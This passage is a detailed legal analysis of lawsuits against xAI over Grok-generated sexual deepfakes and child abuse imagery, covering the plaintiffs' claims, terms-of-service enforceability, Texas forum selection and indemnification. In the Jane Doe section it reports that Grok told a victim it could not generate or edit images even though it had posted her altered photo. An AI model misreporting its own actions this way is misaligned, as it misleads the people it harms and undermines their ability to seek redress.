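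The two cases may differ partly because of how victims find out. Parents in Bentonville know whether Bloodworth photographed their children, and they could go to the police or a lawyer as soon as they heard of his arrest. Harwood allegedly used photographs of numerous people, some of whom may not know he had them. More of them could sue once they find out.

The dates of the alleged use are awkward for xAI. AI Incident Database, citing a paragraph in the first family's complaint, dates the Bloodworth incident to 22 April, more than three months after X announced its restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Harwood's alleged use began before those restrictions. If the April date is right, xAI cannot attribute the Arkansas images to the weeks around New Year, when Grok's image editing was new. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, so it would help to know which of the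 two, if any, Bloodworth used.

xAI's suit may also help the families with a fact they have to prove. They must show that Grok, rather than some other program, produced the images of their children. xAI has now told a court that Bloodworth used Grok to create explicit images of children, which makes it harder for the company to dispute this in general terms. It could still contest whether a particular image came from Grok, or whether it shows a particular child.

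Bloodworth's criminal case overlaps with xAI's suit much more clearly than Harwood's does, so he has a stronger argument for a stay. A stay would also hurt xAI more than it would in Harwood's case, because the families' suits could continue in the meantime and xAI would have to pay its own lawyers while it waited to find out whether it could make Bloodworth reimburse it.

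## What do the people suing xAI over Grok's images allege?

When the first Arkansas family sued in July 2026, xAI was already facing claims in New York, California and London. The people who brought those claims say that xAI built Grok to make sexual images, sold that ability, and left out safeguards that its competitors used. No court is known to have decided whether these allegations are true, including those about what Grok did to each person and what xAI knew about it. The reported rulings concern procedure, such as where a case belongs and whether plaintiffs may withhold their names.

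### Ashley St. Clair

St. Clair sued on 15 January in a New York state court, and xAI had the case moved to federal court. She says X users got Grok to turn pictures from her profile into sexual ones, some of which showed her as a child. Nolan (2026) reported in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* that one image put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas, and that another showed her almost naked, with her toddler's backpack still visible behind her.

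St. Clair calls the damage "completely foreseeable". She needs to show this because negligence law generally makes a company pay only for harm it could reasonably have anticipated. Foreseeability is easier to argue for the later images than for the first ones, since she says that users made more of them the more she complained in public, and that Grok's app and website were still producing them in late January.

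In January, the judge denied St. Clair's request for an emergency order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). Since then, the dispute has mostly been about where the case should be heard. The New York court decided to send it to Texas, where xAI is suing St. Clair over its terms of service. She asked an appeals court to intervene, and the judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime because St. Clair had not shown that she was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). The press appears not to have reported what the appeals court decided.

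### The class action over images posted on X

On 23 January a woman using the name Jane Doe sued xAI in the federal court in San José, California. Her *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026) alleges she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next morning that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to mark it as fake. X at first refused to take it down. When she complained to Grok, the chatbot replied that it could not generate or edit images, but apologised. She says the picture stayed up for three days, more than 100 people viewed it, and she missed about five hours of work without pay.

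Few people would sue a large company over five hours' pay and a week of distress. Class actions are meant for this situation. If the judge approves, a few plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in sexualised or revealing deepfakes without their consent. One of her claims relies on a California statute that gives people at least $750 when a company uses their likeness commercially without permission. If 100,000 people qualified, xAI would owe at least $75 million. But nobody knows how many would, because the published estimates count images rather than people, and include images of invented people.

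Her other claims include negligence, design and manufacturing defects, public nuisance, invasion of privacy and defamation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The defamation claim is that the picture amounts to a false statement about her. It depends heavily on Grok's own account having published the picture, which would not happen with an image someone made privately in the app. Asked for comment, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", as it did to Reuters.

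By July the suit had four plaintiffs. Three of them, including a man who had posted a shirtless picture, are X users who say Grok altered their photographs in the first five days of January, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says someone used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those images did not appear on X.

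### Anonymity and the request for a pause

Federal rules normally require plaintiffs to give their names. In California, federal judges can make an exception when a plaintiff's need for anonymity outweighs the disadvantage to the other side and the public's interest in open courts. They consider how serious the threatened harm is, whether the plaintiff's fear of it is reasonable, and how vulnerable the plaintiff is to retaliation.

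xAI asked the court to make the San José plaintiffs use their real names, arguing that they had not shown pseudonyms were necessary to protect their privacy, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). Judge P. Casey Pitts had already allowed the pseudonyms, and on 30 July he declined to change his mind. He found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

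xAI seems to have had little to gain in court from publishing the plaintiffs' names. It had told the judge that the three X users each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms, so it evidently knew which accounts were theirs. Publication would mainly have revealed their identities to other people. St. Clair, who sued under her own name, regularly faces hostile comments on X, and Nolan reported that she also lost her verified status there and her share of advertising revenue. Naming someone in a case about sexual images also lets strangers know what to search for.

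At the hearing on 30 July, xAI also asked Pitts to pause the suit until related criminal proceedings ended. The most likely basis for this request is section 3509(k) of title 18 of the US Code, which covers civil claims for damages over an injury to a child. If a criminal case over the same events is pending and the child is the victim in it, the court must pause the civil case until every phase of the criminal case is over. With an ordinary stay, the court can choose whether to grant the pause.

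Only one of the four plaintiffs alleges images of herself as a child, so the rule could hardly have covered the other three. A pause would still have helped xAI, since criminal cases can take years and the plaintiffs would probably have had to wait for the company's internal records about Grok's safeguards. In late September, Pitts refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If xAI based its request for a pause on section 3509(k), he must have concluded that the section did not apply, at least to the whole case.

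### The Tennessee teenagers

On 16 March three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed a second class action in San José. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) alleges that a man whom one of them knew and trusted used AI to make realistic sexual images and videos of them from yearbook and social media pictures, and from photographs that one of the girls had sent him. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents the teenagers, says he traded the results online for sexual images of other minors and has since been arrested. One of the teenagers has recurring nightmares, and all three will receive a notification each time their images turn up in a criminal case, because NCMEC holds the files in a national database.

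The complaint makes 13 claims. The most important rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes sue the people or companies that committed them. A successful plaintiff can recover $150,000 without proving the amount of her loss, compared with $750 for misuse of a likeness. Lieff Cabraser says the class consists of thousands of minors, and 2,000 successful claims under Masha's Law would total $300 million.

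To sue under Masha's Law, the teenagers have to accuse xAI of the crimes of producing, possessing and distributing CSAM. They argue that a user only types a request, and that the model then carries out every step of generating the picture on xAI's servers, which store the finished file and send it to the customer. These crimes also require knowledge, and the complaint alleges that xAI knew Grok could produce CSAM and was producing it, which is different from knowing about these particular images. A separate claim under federal trafficking law accuses xAI of benefiting financially from a sex trafficking venture.

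The teenagers' connection to xAI is uncertain. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that the man did not use Grok or X. He used an unnamed app, which the teenagers said in March ran on xAI's model. They alleged that xAI licenses its models to app makers, often abroad, partly to "outsource the liability". But they made the licensing allegation "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they think something is true but cannot yet show it.

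The complaint cites as evidence of licensing a service for other companies that xAI announced on 28 January 2026. But one of the girls had already learned of the images in early December, so if the app used xAI's model at all, it must have relied on some earlier arrangement.

In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, alleging that the app relied on its tools. Stability AI lets anyone download its models, which makes it easier for users to remove restrictions. The plaintiffs say the company weakened its safeguards after a more restricted version proved unpopular. Stability AI told NPR that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*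 (2026).

An app can use more than one company's model, so the change does not necessarily contradict the original claim. But it gives xAI an obvious defence to the teenagers' claims, that someone else's model made the pictures. The case against xAI now depends much more on two plaintiffs who joined in July, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin. Both say men used Grok itself to make CSAM from ordinary photographs of them, taken when they were about 11 and 14.

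### What xAI allegedly did itself

The two San José complaints describe Grok's design in similar terms, and both list precautions that they call standard in the industry. These include filtering training data, prompts and finished images, and hiring outsiders to attack the system before release. The January complaint alleges that each precaution would have prevented the deepfakes if xAI had used it properly. That is too confident, because users do get past individual filters. The more general claim that precautions can help prevent such images has better support, since competing chatbots refused every prompt Reuters tried on them.

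The March complaint goes further and alleges that xAI used none of the standard methods, but its own contents suggest that xAI used some. The methods it lists include instructing the model to avoid abusive content, banning such content in the terms of service and reporting CSAM to the authorities. xAI does all three to some extent, and the complaint mentions an instruction to Grok not to create CSAM. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that these measures were inadequate.

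A model that has learned to draw naked adults and has also learned what children look like can combine the two. The March complaint therefore concludes that the only way to be sure of preventing CSAM is to forbid all sexually explicit images, which it says every other major developer of large image models does. That may be right if the aim is certainty. A company that permits adult nudity can still reduce the risk by checking the apparent age of the people in each image, but these checks will miss some images, and at Grok's volume even a low error rate could mean many.

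The complaint cites a researcher who in January looked at about 800 archived links to images and videos from Grok Imagine and found that slightly under 10% appeared to contain CSAM. Archived links are not a random sample, so the figure is a poor guide to the overall rate. It does suggest that some of the worst material did not come from Grok's public account, the source CCDH and the New York Times used for their counts.

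The January complaint also calls two aspects of how Grok worked on X design defects. Grok published its edits automatically, and xAI had given it no way to delete a post when the person in the picture asked. These are perhaps the easiest of the alleged defects for a jury to understand, because xAI could have fixed them without changing what images the model could generate.

The plaintiffs' claims about marketing rely mostly on public statements by xAI and its staff. An employee promoted a "spicy mode that can do nudity" shortly before Grok Imagine came out in August 2025. Musk later defended the mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats. According to the March complaint, he was referring to pornography's role in the success of VHS. The January complaint describes the period from 24 December to 8 January, when anyone on X could edit images without paying,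 as a kind of free trial. xAI then charged for the feature. xAI will presumably point out that advertising nudity is not the same as advertising nudity of real people without their consent.

xAI's competitors also have a worse record than the plaintiffs imply. NPR reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users edit images to show people in bikinis. Google's and OpenAI's images carried digital watermarks disclosing that AI had made them, but xAI's did not. When NPR tried the prompt "put her in a bikini" in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, and a free version of Grok showed an error.

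### How xAI responded to the police

The most specific allegation about xAI's own conduct comes from the Wyoming plaintiff, Jane Doe 4. She says a man in her family used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from one childhood photograph, then traded them online. US law requires companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single report about her, in February 2026, after the man asked for an image of a violent sexual assault.

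The report allegedly contained the original, innocent photograph but none of the images Grok had made from it. It also allegedly left out the man's internet address, which police needed to find him. Lieff Cabraser says investigators asked xAI for the address several times and received no answer, which delayed them for weeks. If the account is accurate, either xAI's systems missed almost all of the 7,000 files or the company noticed more than it reported. xAI did not respond to NPR's questions.

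The amended complaint presents this as part of a pattern. It says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company left out information about the user. That would make the 73,000 reports xAI says it made in 2026 much less impressive. But Michigan Public quotes a March report in which NCMEC said many companies send reports without enough information to act on, because the law does not require it. An incomplete report might therefore be legal. Ignoring investigators who follow up is harder to excuse, though it matters legally whether the investigators merely asked or had a court order.

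The same plaintiff's lawyer says police told her client that the man preferred Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models did. If he said this to investigators, it would be useful evidence on the design claims, but for now the claim rests on the lawyer's account.

### The abuse survivor

On 17 August, Chen (2026) reported in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* on another woman who said Grok had made CSAM from her childhood photographs. On 26 August, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed a different kind of case in the federal court for Northern California.

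One plaintiff is a woman whose abuse was recorded and circulated decades before Grok existed. She says Grok generated new abusive images from the old ones, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She also accuses xAI of training its models on CSAM. According to Gizmodo, hers is the first suit to make that claim, and earlier suits focused on missing safeguards.

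Press accounts describe the training claim in two ways. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports the claim that xAI trained Grok on real images of abuse. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the claim that xAI feeds Grok's own abusive output back into its training. The complaint may well allege both, but the two claims would need different evidence. Police and child protection groups keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a company can check its training data against them, so xAI should have been able to catch any old, catalogued pictures in its data. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so xAI would have needed a classifier to recognise it.

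xAI would have difficulty blaming users for what either claim alleges, because users do not choose the training data. Either claim would also be hard for an outsider to prove, because xAI controls the records of what it trained on. The survivor's best chance of finding out is to get past xAI's early objections and demand those records. The suit has one plaintiff so far, although CyberScoop attributed it to "thousands of real victims", who are the people she hopes to represent. The press appears to have reported no significant ruling in the case by early December.

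### Jess Asato's claim in London

Asato, a British Labour MP, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court on 3 June. She says that in January users got Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and an explicit video showing preparations for a sexual assault on her. People then shared the images on X and used them to make more. She wants damages, formal recognition that her treatment was illegal, and a court order requiring xAI to follow UK law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*.

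She is suing for misuse of private information and for breaches of data protection law, so her claim does not depend on calling Grok a defective product. Misuse of private information covers information that a person can reasonably expect to keep private. xAI could object that an invented body reveals nothing private about her, but the Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether or not it is true. Data protection law regulates what companies do with personal data, which includes photographs of identifiable people. She can therefore argue that xAI itself broke the law by how it handled her photograph, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

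Stanciuc calls Asato's case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. Asato is also taking a financial risk that the American plaintiffs mostly avoid, because in England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. The press does not appear to have reported any ruling in her case.

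## Do xAI's terms of service bind its users, and must disputes be heard in Texas?

xAI's case against Harwood depends on his having agreed to its terms of service. In 2026 two California federal judges found that Grok's sign-up page gave users too little notice of those terms to bind them. Courts have more often enforced the separate terms of X, which xAI has also relied on. The answer therefore varies from user to user, and it can depend on something as small as the colour of a link.

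### How a website forms a contract

People can bind themselves to a contract they have never read. In August, the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers California, restated the usual test in a case about the alarm company SimpliSafe. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that shows agreement, such as clicking a button. A user who actually knew about the terms cannot avoid them by arguing that the notice was hard to see.

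Lawyers classify online contracts by how much a user must do to agree. In a browsewrap, the terms are posted somewhere on the site and using the site counts as agreement. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press "I agree", and a scrollwrap puts that button at the end of the full text. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* explains that courts are least likely to enforce browsewraps, because they give the least notice and require no act of agreement. Grok uses a sign-in wrap, which falls between these extremes and consists of a line of text saying that anyone who continues agrees to the linked terms.

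Rulings on sign-in wraps are hard to predict because judges have to assess how a page looks. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes two opposite appeals court rulings from 2026. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that a consumer was not bound by the terms because the link to them was too hard to notice, while the Sixth Circuit held a Rocket Mortgage customer to an arbitration clause.

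### X's terms and xAI's terms

Either of two contracts may apply to Grok's users. xAI's terms cover Grok's own app and website, and X's terms cover the social network, where Grok's public account answers posts. The Harwood complaint relies on xAI's terms, according to Techdirt. Reports disagree about which terms xAI accuses Bloodworth of breaking. In the San José class action over images posted on X, the company relies on X's terms.

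xAI also keeps changing its contract. It issued at least six versions between February 2025 and May 2026. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* detected one on 5 November 2025, about a month before Harwood's alleged use began. That version halved the time users have to bring federal claims, from two years to one, and extended the Texas court requirement to disputes with affiliates such as X Corp. The next known version, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 10 April, after his alleged use had ended.

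### What two judges made of Grok's sign-up page

Austin Skaggs created a Grok account in September 2025 and later sued xAI, alleging that it disclosed users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page he used, which had a black background and buttons for X, email, Apple and Google. Below the buttons were a line for people who already had an account, empty space and, at the bottom, a grey sentence saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms.

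Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the transfer on 13 August. She reasoned that people who have picked one sign-up method have no reason to read about the others. Even someone who chose the lowest button would next see a line meant for existing users, and would probably stop reading there. Google's logo was the only colourful thing on the screen. The links to the terms were white within light grey text, and ordinary headings on the page were also white.

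xAI had a second argument, that Skaggs agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message, because the chat page says so. Freeman thought that notice was no better. The box for typing was in the top third of the page, the notice was at the bottom, and the links were not even underlined. She did accept that someone who opens an optional account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply. But expecting terms is no substitute for being able to see them.

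The second case concerned subscription charges. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 for a month of the SuperGrok subscription in July. He says xAI then charged him for three more months that he had not knowingly agreed to. On the day it lost in Skaggs, xAI asked another judge in the same district, Noël Wise, to send Rose's proposed class action to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court.

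Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that Wise refused to force arbitration on 22 October. Rose did not deny creating the account, but he said the page had not clearly shown him the terms, and Wise agreed. He had chosen "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons, and did not need the rest of the page after that. xAI argued that the page was uncluttered and that a reasonable user would take in the whole column. Wise accepted that a plain page can focus attention, but pointed out that in the cases xAI cited, users had also expressly acknowledged the terms. She found Freeman's analysis of the design persuasive and adopted it.

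Both judges decided only whether a contract existed and did not rule on xAI's alleged conduct. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the page "clearly deficient" under recent Ninth Circuit law in his blog post *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, and said xAI could have avoided the result with trivially easy fixes. A required checkbox would probably have prevented both rulings against xAI.

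The Rose ruling may be more important because federal law lets a company appeal immediately when a judge refuses to order arbitration. An appeal of an order refusing to transfer a case usually has to wait until the case ends. Appealing the Rose ruling would also pause Rose's case, which gives xAI another reason to do it. The press appears not to have reported an appeal by early December.

### Whether the rulings would help Harwood

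Neither decision binds the Texas court that has Harwood's case. Both judges applied California law, and the Texas court would probably apply the law of Texas or South Carolina. Courts in those states also look for notice and agreement, but another judge could find the same page clear enough.

Harwood probably saw much the same sign-up screen as Rose and Skaggs. Wise treated the screens those two saw, six months apart, as identical. Harwood allegedly began using Grok less than three months after Skaggs signed up, and xAI was still defending the design in May 2026. His screen may have been different if xAI changed the page in the autumn and then changed it back, or if he signed up another way, such as through the phone app.

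The weakness of the sign-up page would matter much less if xAI ever made Harwood click to accept its terms. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a May 2026 decision that Proskauer discusses, a Pennsylvania federal court held some of the people suing over the same service to updated terms because they had gone through a click-through screen, but released one who had used only an earlier screen.

xAI could also try to prove that he actually knew about the terms. The refusals it describes would have told him that Grok had rules, but not that he had signed a contract with xAI. An email about the terms, or a suspension notice that linked to them, would be better evidence. The two accounts he allegedly opened would show that he passed through the sign-up process twice, which helps xAI a little, although someone who overlooks a notice once can easily overlook it again.

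If Harwood never agreed to the terms, the contract claims fail regardless of his alleged conduct. xAI could still ban him, and the prosecution in South Carolina would continue. But he has to raise the objection himself, and if he defaults, the court would not test it. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), Wise, the judge who ruled against xAI in Rose, sent the case to Texas under X's terms after the plaintiff failed to oppose the transfer.

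### The "Got it" button

Many people joined X long before its terms mentioned Texas, so X has to show that they accepted later changes. Its current approach dates from November 2024. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*, the company published new terms a month before they took effect, notified users through a prompt in the app, and ran a banner across its terms of service pages. The prompt is much better evidence than the banner, since few people visit those pages.

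In San José, xAI relies on the "Got it" clicks of the three plaintiffs who use X. It adds that they kept using X through June, which the terms count as consent. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen or said which plaintiff saw which one, KQED reported. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. The lawyers also objected that X had revised the terms during the lawsuit.

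The button's wording is a problem for xAI because clicking "Got it" may show only that a person has seen the message or wants to dismiss it. "I agree" would be harder to dispute. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said that clicking a button counts as agreement only if the notice tells the user that it will, so much depends on the text around X's button. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on updated terms and that "the details of how the user interface appears matter a ton".

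X's next terms applied the Texas clause to pending disputes as well as future ones, according to CryptoRank's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*. They took effect on 15 January, after Grok had allegedly altered the three users' photographs, and the first plaintiff sued eight days later. A court might well hesitate to let a company change the terms that govern a past harm through a notice that users can dismiss in a second.

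A court may also find that a company that can change its terms whenever it likes has promised nothing in return. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce a rent payment website's arbitration clause for this reason, over one judge's dissent. It applied Maryland law, so the ruling does not govern xAI's cases, but a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas had reached a similar result under Texas law in *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009). xAI reserves the right to modify its terms, and whether that makes any of its clauses unenforceable depends on the limits it placed on that right, such as advance notice or an exception for existing disputes.

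A judge who finds a valid forum-selection clause that covers the case must normally enforce it. Since Judge Pitts kept the San José case in California, xAI presumably failed to persuade him that a valid agreement existed or that it covered the case. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, was also an obstacle to moving the whole case.

### Why xAI wants Texas

The forum-selection clause in xAI's current *Terms of Service* requires disputes to be heard in the courts of two Texas counties: Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, or Wichita County, which includes Wichita Falls. If a court finds that clause unenforceable, the dispute goes to arbitration. Users also give up class actions, as far as the law allows.

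In *Atlantic Marine v. US District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court said that federal judges should enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but the most exceptional cases. Inconvenience is rarely enough to defeat one. In a suit by the AI company Eliza Labs, the plaintiffs could not show "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The dispute is therefore usually about whether the user agreed to the clause. In Skaggs, xAI cited five rulings that had enforced such clauses, and Freeman distinguished all of them.

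| Case | Date | Evidence that the user agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. X Corp.* | 1 October 2025 | The court did not examine it | Clause enforced |
| *Eliza Labs v. X Corp.* | 27 October 2025 | Plaintiffs conceded seeing the terms | Clause enforced |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* | 6 November 2025 | Blue links, a month-long banner and press coverage | Clause enforced |
| *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.* | 20 November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons | Clause enforced |
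| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | 23 June 2026 | St. Clair conceded seeing the terms | Clause enforced |
| *Skaggs v. X.AI* | 13 August 2026 | Grey notice at the foot of Grok's pages | Transfer refused |
| San José class action | 28 September 2026 | "Got it" clicks, according to xAI | Transfer refused |
| *Rose v. X.AI* | 22 October 2026 | The same sign-up page as in Skaggs | Arbitration refused |

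X had better-designed links in some cases, helpful concessions in others, and some weak opponents, so these results don't show that judges trust X more than xAI. The plaintiff in Taddeo-Waite, who sued over a post about his young daughter, had no lawyer. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court enforced the clause even though the plaintiff had signed up through Google, and that it criticised X for relying on a screenshot from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

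Besides choosing a convenient court for xAI, the clause can give that court power over Harwood. A Texas court normally has no power over a South Carolina resident merely because he used a company's website. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Selection Clauses* explains that agreeing to a forum can supply that power. If the terms do not bind Harwood, xAI may have sued on the wrong legal theory and in the wrong state. He would have to object early, because a defendant who responds without contesting the court's power over him gives up that objection.

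### Wichita Falls and Judge O'Connor

xAI filed the Harwood case in the Wichita Falls division of the Northern District of Texas, where it went to O'Connor. This choice may not match the contract. The 2025 clause that PPC Land quotes sends disputes "exclusively" to the state and federal courts in Tarrant County. Wichita County appeared in the version of April 2026, almost two months after Harwood allegedly stopped using Grok. If the November 2025 version kept the older wording, xAI sued him in a place that his contract didn't name.

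xAI might answer that the newer terms apply, but it would be hard to show that Harwood accepted them by using Grok after he had stopped. The practical gain for him would be small, since the likely remedy is to move the case to Fort Worth, in the same district. O'Connor sits there too, though he would no longer be quite so certain to get the case.

Critics say xAI files where it does because it can predict which judge it will get. Techdirt called O'Connor "Musk's favorite judge", and Goldman described X's Texas clause to KQED as "a form of judge shopping". Most federal courts assign cases at random among their judges. The Northern District of Texas assigns them by division, as Nolan explains, so a company that picks a small division can largely predict its judge. X's headquarters in Bastrop are outside the district, which makes it harder to justify the choice as convenient.

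O'Connor's shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, have added to the suspicion. His disclosure for 2023 showed holdings of between $15,000 and $50,000, according to ABA Journal's *If you want to sue X, it has to be in Texas*. Tesla is not a party to xAI's suits, so the shares would not automatically disqualify him. He has stepped aside from at least one case involving X and declined to do so in others. The article also cites NPR's description of "pro-Musk ruling after pro-Musk ruling" in X's suit against Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media.

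None of this makes the clause invalid. *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause*, from Transnational Litigation Blog, argues that judges should enforce it if X can offer any plausible reason for the location, such as having lawyers in Dallas. If judges in one state could ignore a contract because they considered judges elsewhere biased, many other agreements would be at risk. That rule seems right for disputes between companies, but less fair to a user who never noticed the clause.

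A judge may leave a case where it was filed if no party asks to move it. In X and xAI's 2025 suit against Apple and OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas gave the defendants until 9 October to request a transfer out of Fort Worth. Neither did, although both said the case did not belong there. Harwood, who also has criminal charges to fight, is less likely than Apple to spend money disputing venue.

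### xAI v. St. Clair

xAI's most aggressive use of the clause so far has been against St. Clair, who says Grok harmed her. xAI sued her in Texas almost as soon as it learned of her New York suit, claiming that its terms of service forbade her to sue anywhere else.

St. Clair told Nolan that the countersuit was "really just ridiculous". She argued that the terms do not apply because her complaint is about images that other people had Grok make of her, not about her own use of the platform. The argument is appealing because a bystander who had no account, and so never agreed to the terms, could bring the same claim. But forum-selection clauses often cover any dispute related to a service, and a court may read that wording to include harm that one user causes another.

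It was also unclear what might count as agreeing to the terms. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* warned in its headline that victims who asked Grok for help could end up in Musk's chosen court. On that theory, a woman who asks the chatbot to take down a fake picture accepts xAI's terms by doing so. That result would be harsh and, after Skaggs, hard to defend if it rested only on a faint notice.

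The New York court did not have to resolve this for St. Clair because she conceded that she had seen the terms. Judge Andrew Carter enforced the clause in June. In July, the court refused to delay the transfer, which is the latest reported ruling on where her claims belong.

xAI's own suit is a separate matter. In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw it out as "jurisdictional bullying", saying that xAI was trying to use the clause to preempt her case, according to Law360. On 10 August xAI asked the court to keep the suit alive. The press does not appear to have reported a decision from O'Connor by early December.

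It is unclear what xAI can still gain from the suit. The usual remedy when someone sues in the wrong court is to move the case, and xAI has already won that order. It can still claim its losses, but these would mainly be the legal fees it spent on the move, and courts disagree about whether a company can recover those as damages. The suit may have been more useful as pressure, since a victim deciding whether to sue xAI in her home state now has to consider that the company might sue her for doing so.

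The terms of X, an xAI affiliate, once sent disputes to San Francisco. In 2025 Media Matters sued X in California, saying that X had broken those terms by suing the group elsewhere. X asked the court to dismiss or transfer the case, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and/or Transfer* (2025) let it go ahead. The order gives xAI some support for arguing that suing in the wrong place can be a breach of contract.

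## Can xAI make a user pay for lawsuits over Grok's images?

xAI probably can't make a user pay for most of these lawsuits, even if the user agreed to its terms. The victims mainly accuse xAI itself of carelessness, and under Texas law a company can pass on the cost of its own negligence only with explicit contract wording. xAI's indemnification clause has no such wording. Harwood and Bloodworth also probably don't have enough money to cover a serious lawsuit.

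### What the user promises

xAI quotes the clause in its complaint against Harwood, in a passage that Techdirt reproduced. The user agrees to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the company. Defending goes further than covering losses, because it means taking on the company's legal defence while the case is still going, rather than paying it back at the end. Courts usually treat "hold harmless" as another way of saying "indemnify".

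The promise also protects xAI's affiliates, officers, directors, employees and agents. X Corp., which the Arkansas families are suing too, would presumably qualify, and so might Musk. The losses it covers include damages, liabilities and "reasonable attorneys' fees".

xAI seems to want only its defence costs from Harwood. Tech Brew described a broader demand that he cover the company's financial losses, but PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* is more reliable on this point because it quotes the complaint's request for "reasonable expenses incurred defending itself".

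Four things trigger the promise: using Grok, the user's content or Grok's output, breaking the terms or the law, and any third-party claim that results. Only the third requires the user to have done anything wrong. If someone asks Grok for a picture of an invented woman, and the result happens to look like a real woman who then sues xAI, the promise still applies to that user.

Texas courts generally read indemnification clauses as covering claims by third parties, not disputes between the two parties to the contract. On that reading, xAI can't use the clause to recover damages for harm to its reputation or the cost of suing Harwood. xAI could reply that the clause lists third-party claims separately, so its other triggers must also cover disputes between xAI and the user. But then a victim who uses Grok herself might have to pay for xAI's defence against her own lawsuit, which few judges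 would accept.

The clause in xAI's April 2026 terms is shorter and no longer limits legal fees to reasonable ones. The complaint presumably quotes an earlier version, from the period when Harwood allegedly used Grok. The April terms don't cover Grok on X, which falls under X's own terms. If the earlier version made the same exception, the clause never covered the millions of images that Grok's public account posted around New Year.

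### Which state's law applies

The April terms choose Texas law, as do xAI's current terms of 27 October. The version that would bind Harwood very likely did the same, since it already sent disputes to Texas courts. Federal judges in Texas normally respect such a choice, unless another state has a much stronger interest in the dispute and applying Texas law would defeat one of that state's fundamental policies.

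The choice of state law may not matter much. South Carolina and Arkansas, where the two men live, also require clear and unequivocal wording before a contract can make one party pay for the other's negligence, though Texas is stricter about what that wording must be.

### Why the missing word "negligence" matters

Texas's express negligence rule comes from *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987). Ethyl had hired Daniel, and one of Daniel's employees was injured and sued Ethyl for negligence. Ethyl wanted Daniel to pay under an indemnification clause in their contract. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against Ethyl because the contract did not specifically state that Daniel would cover Ethyl's own negligence.

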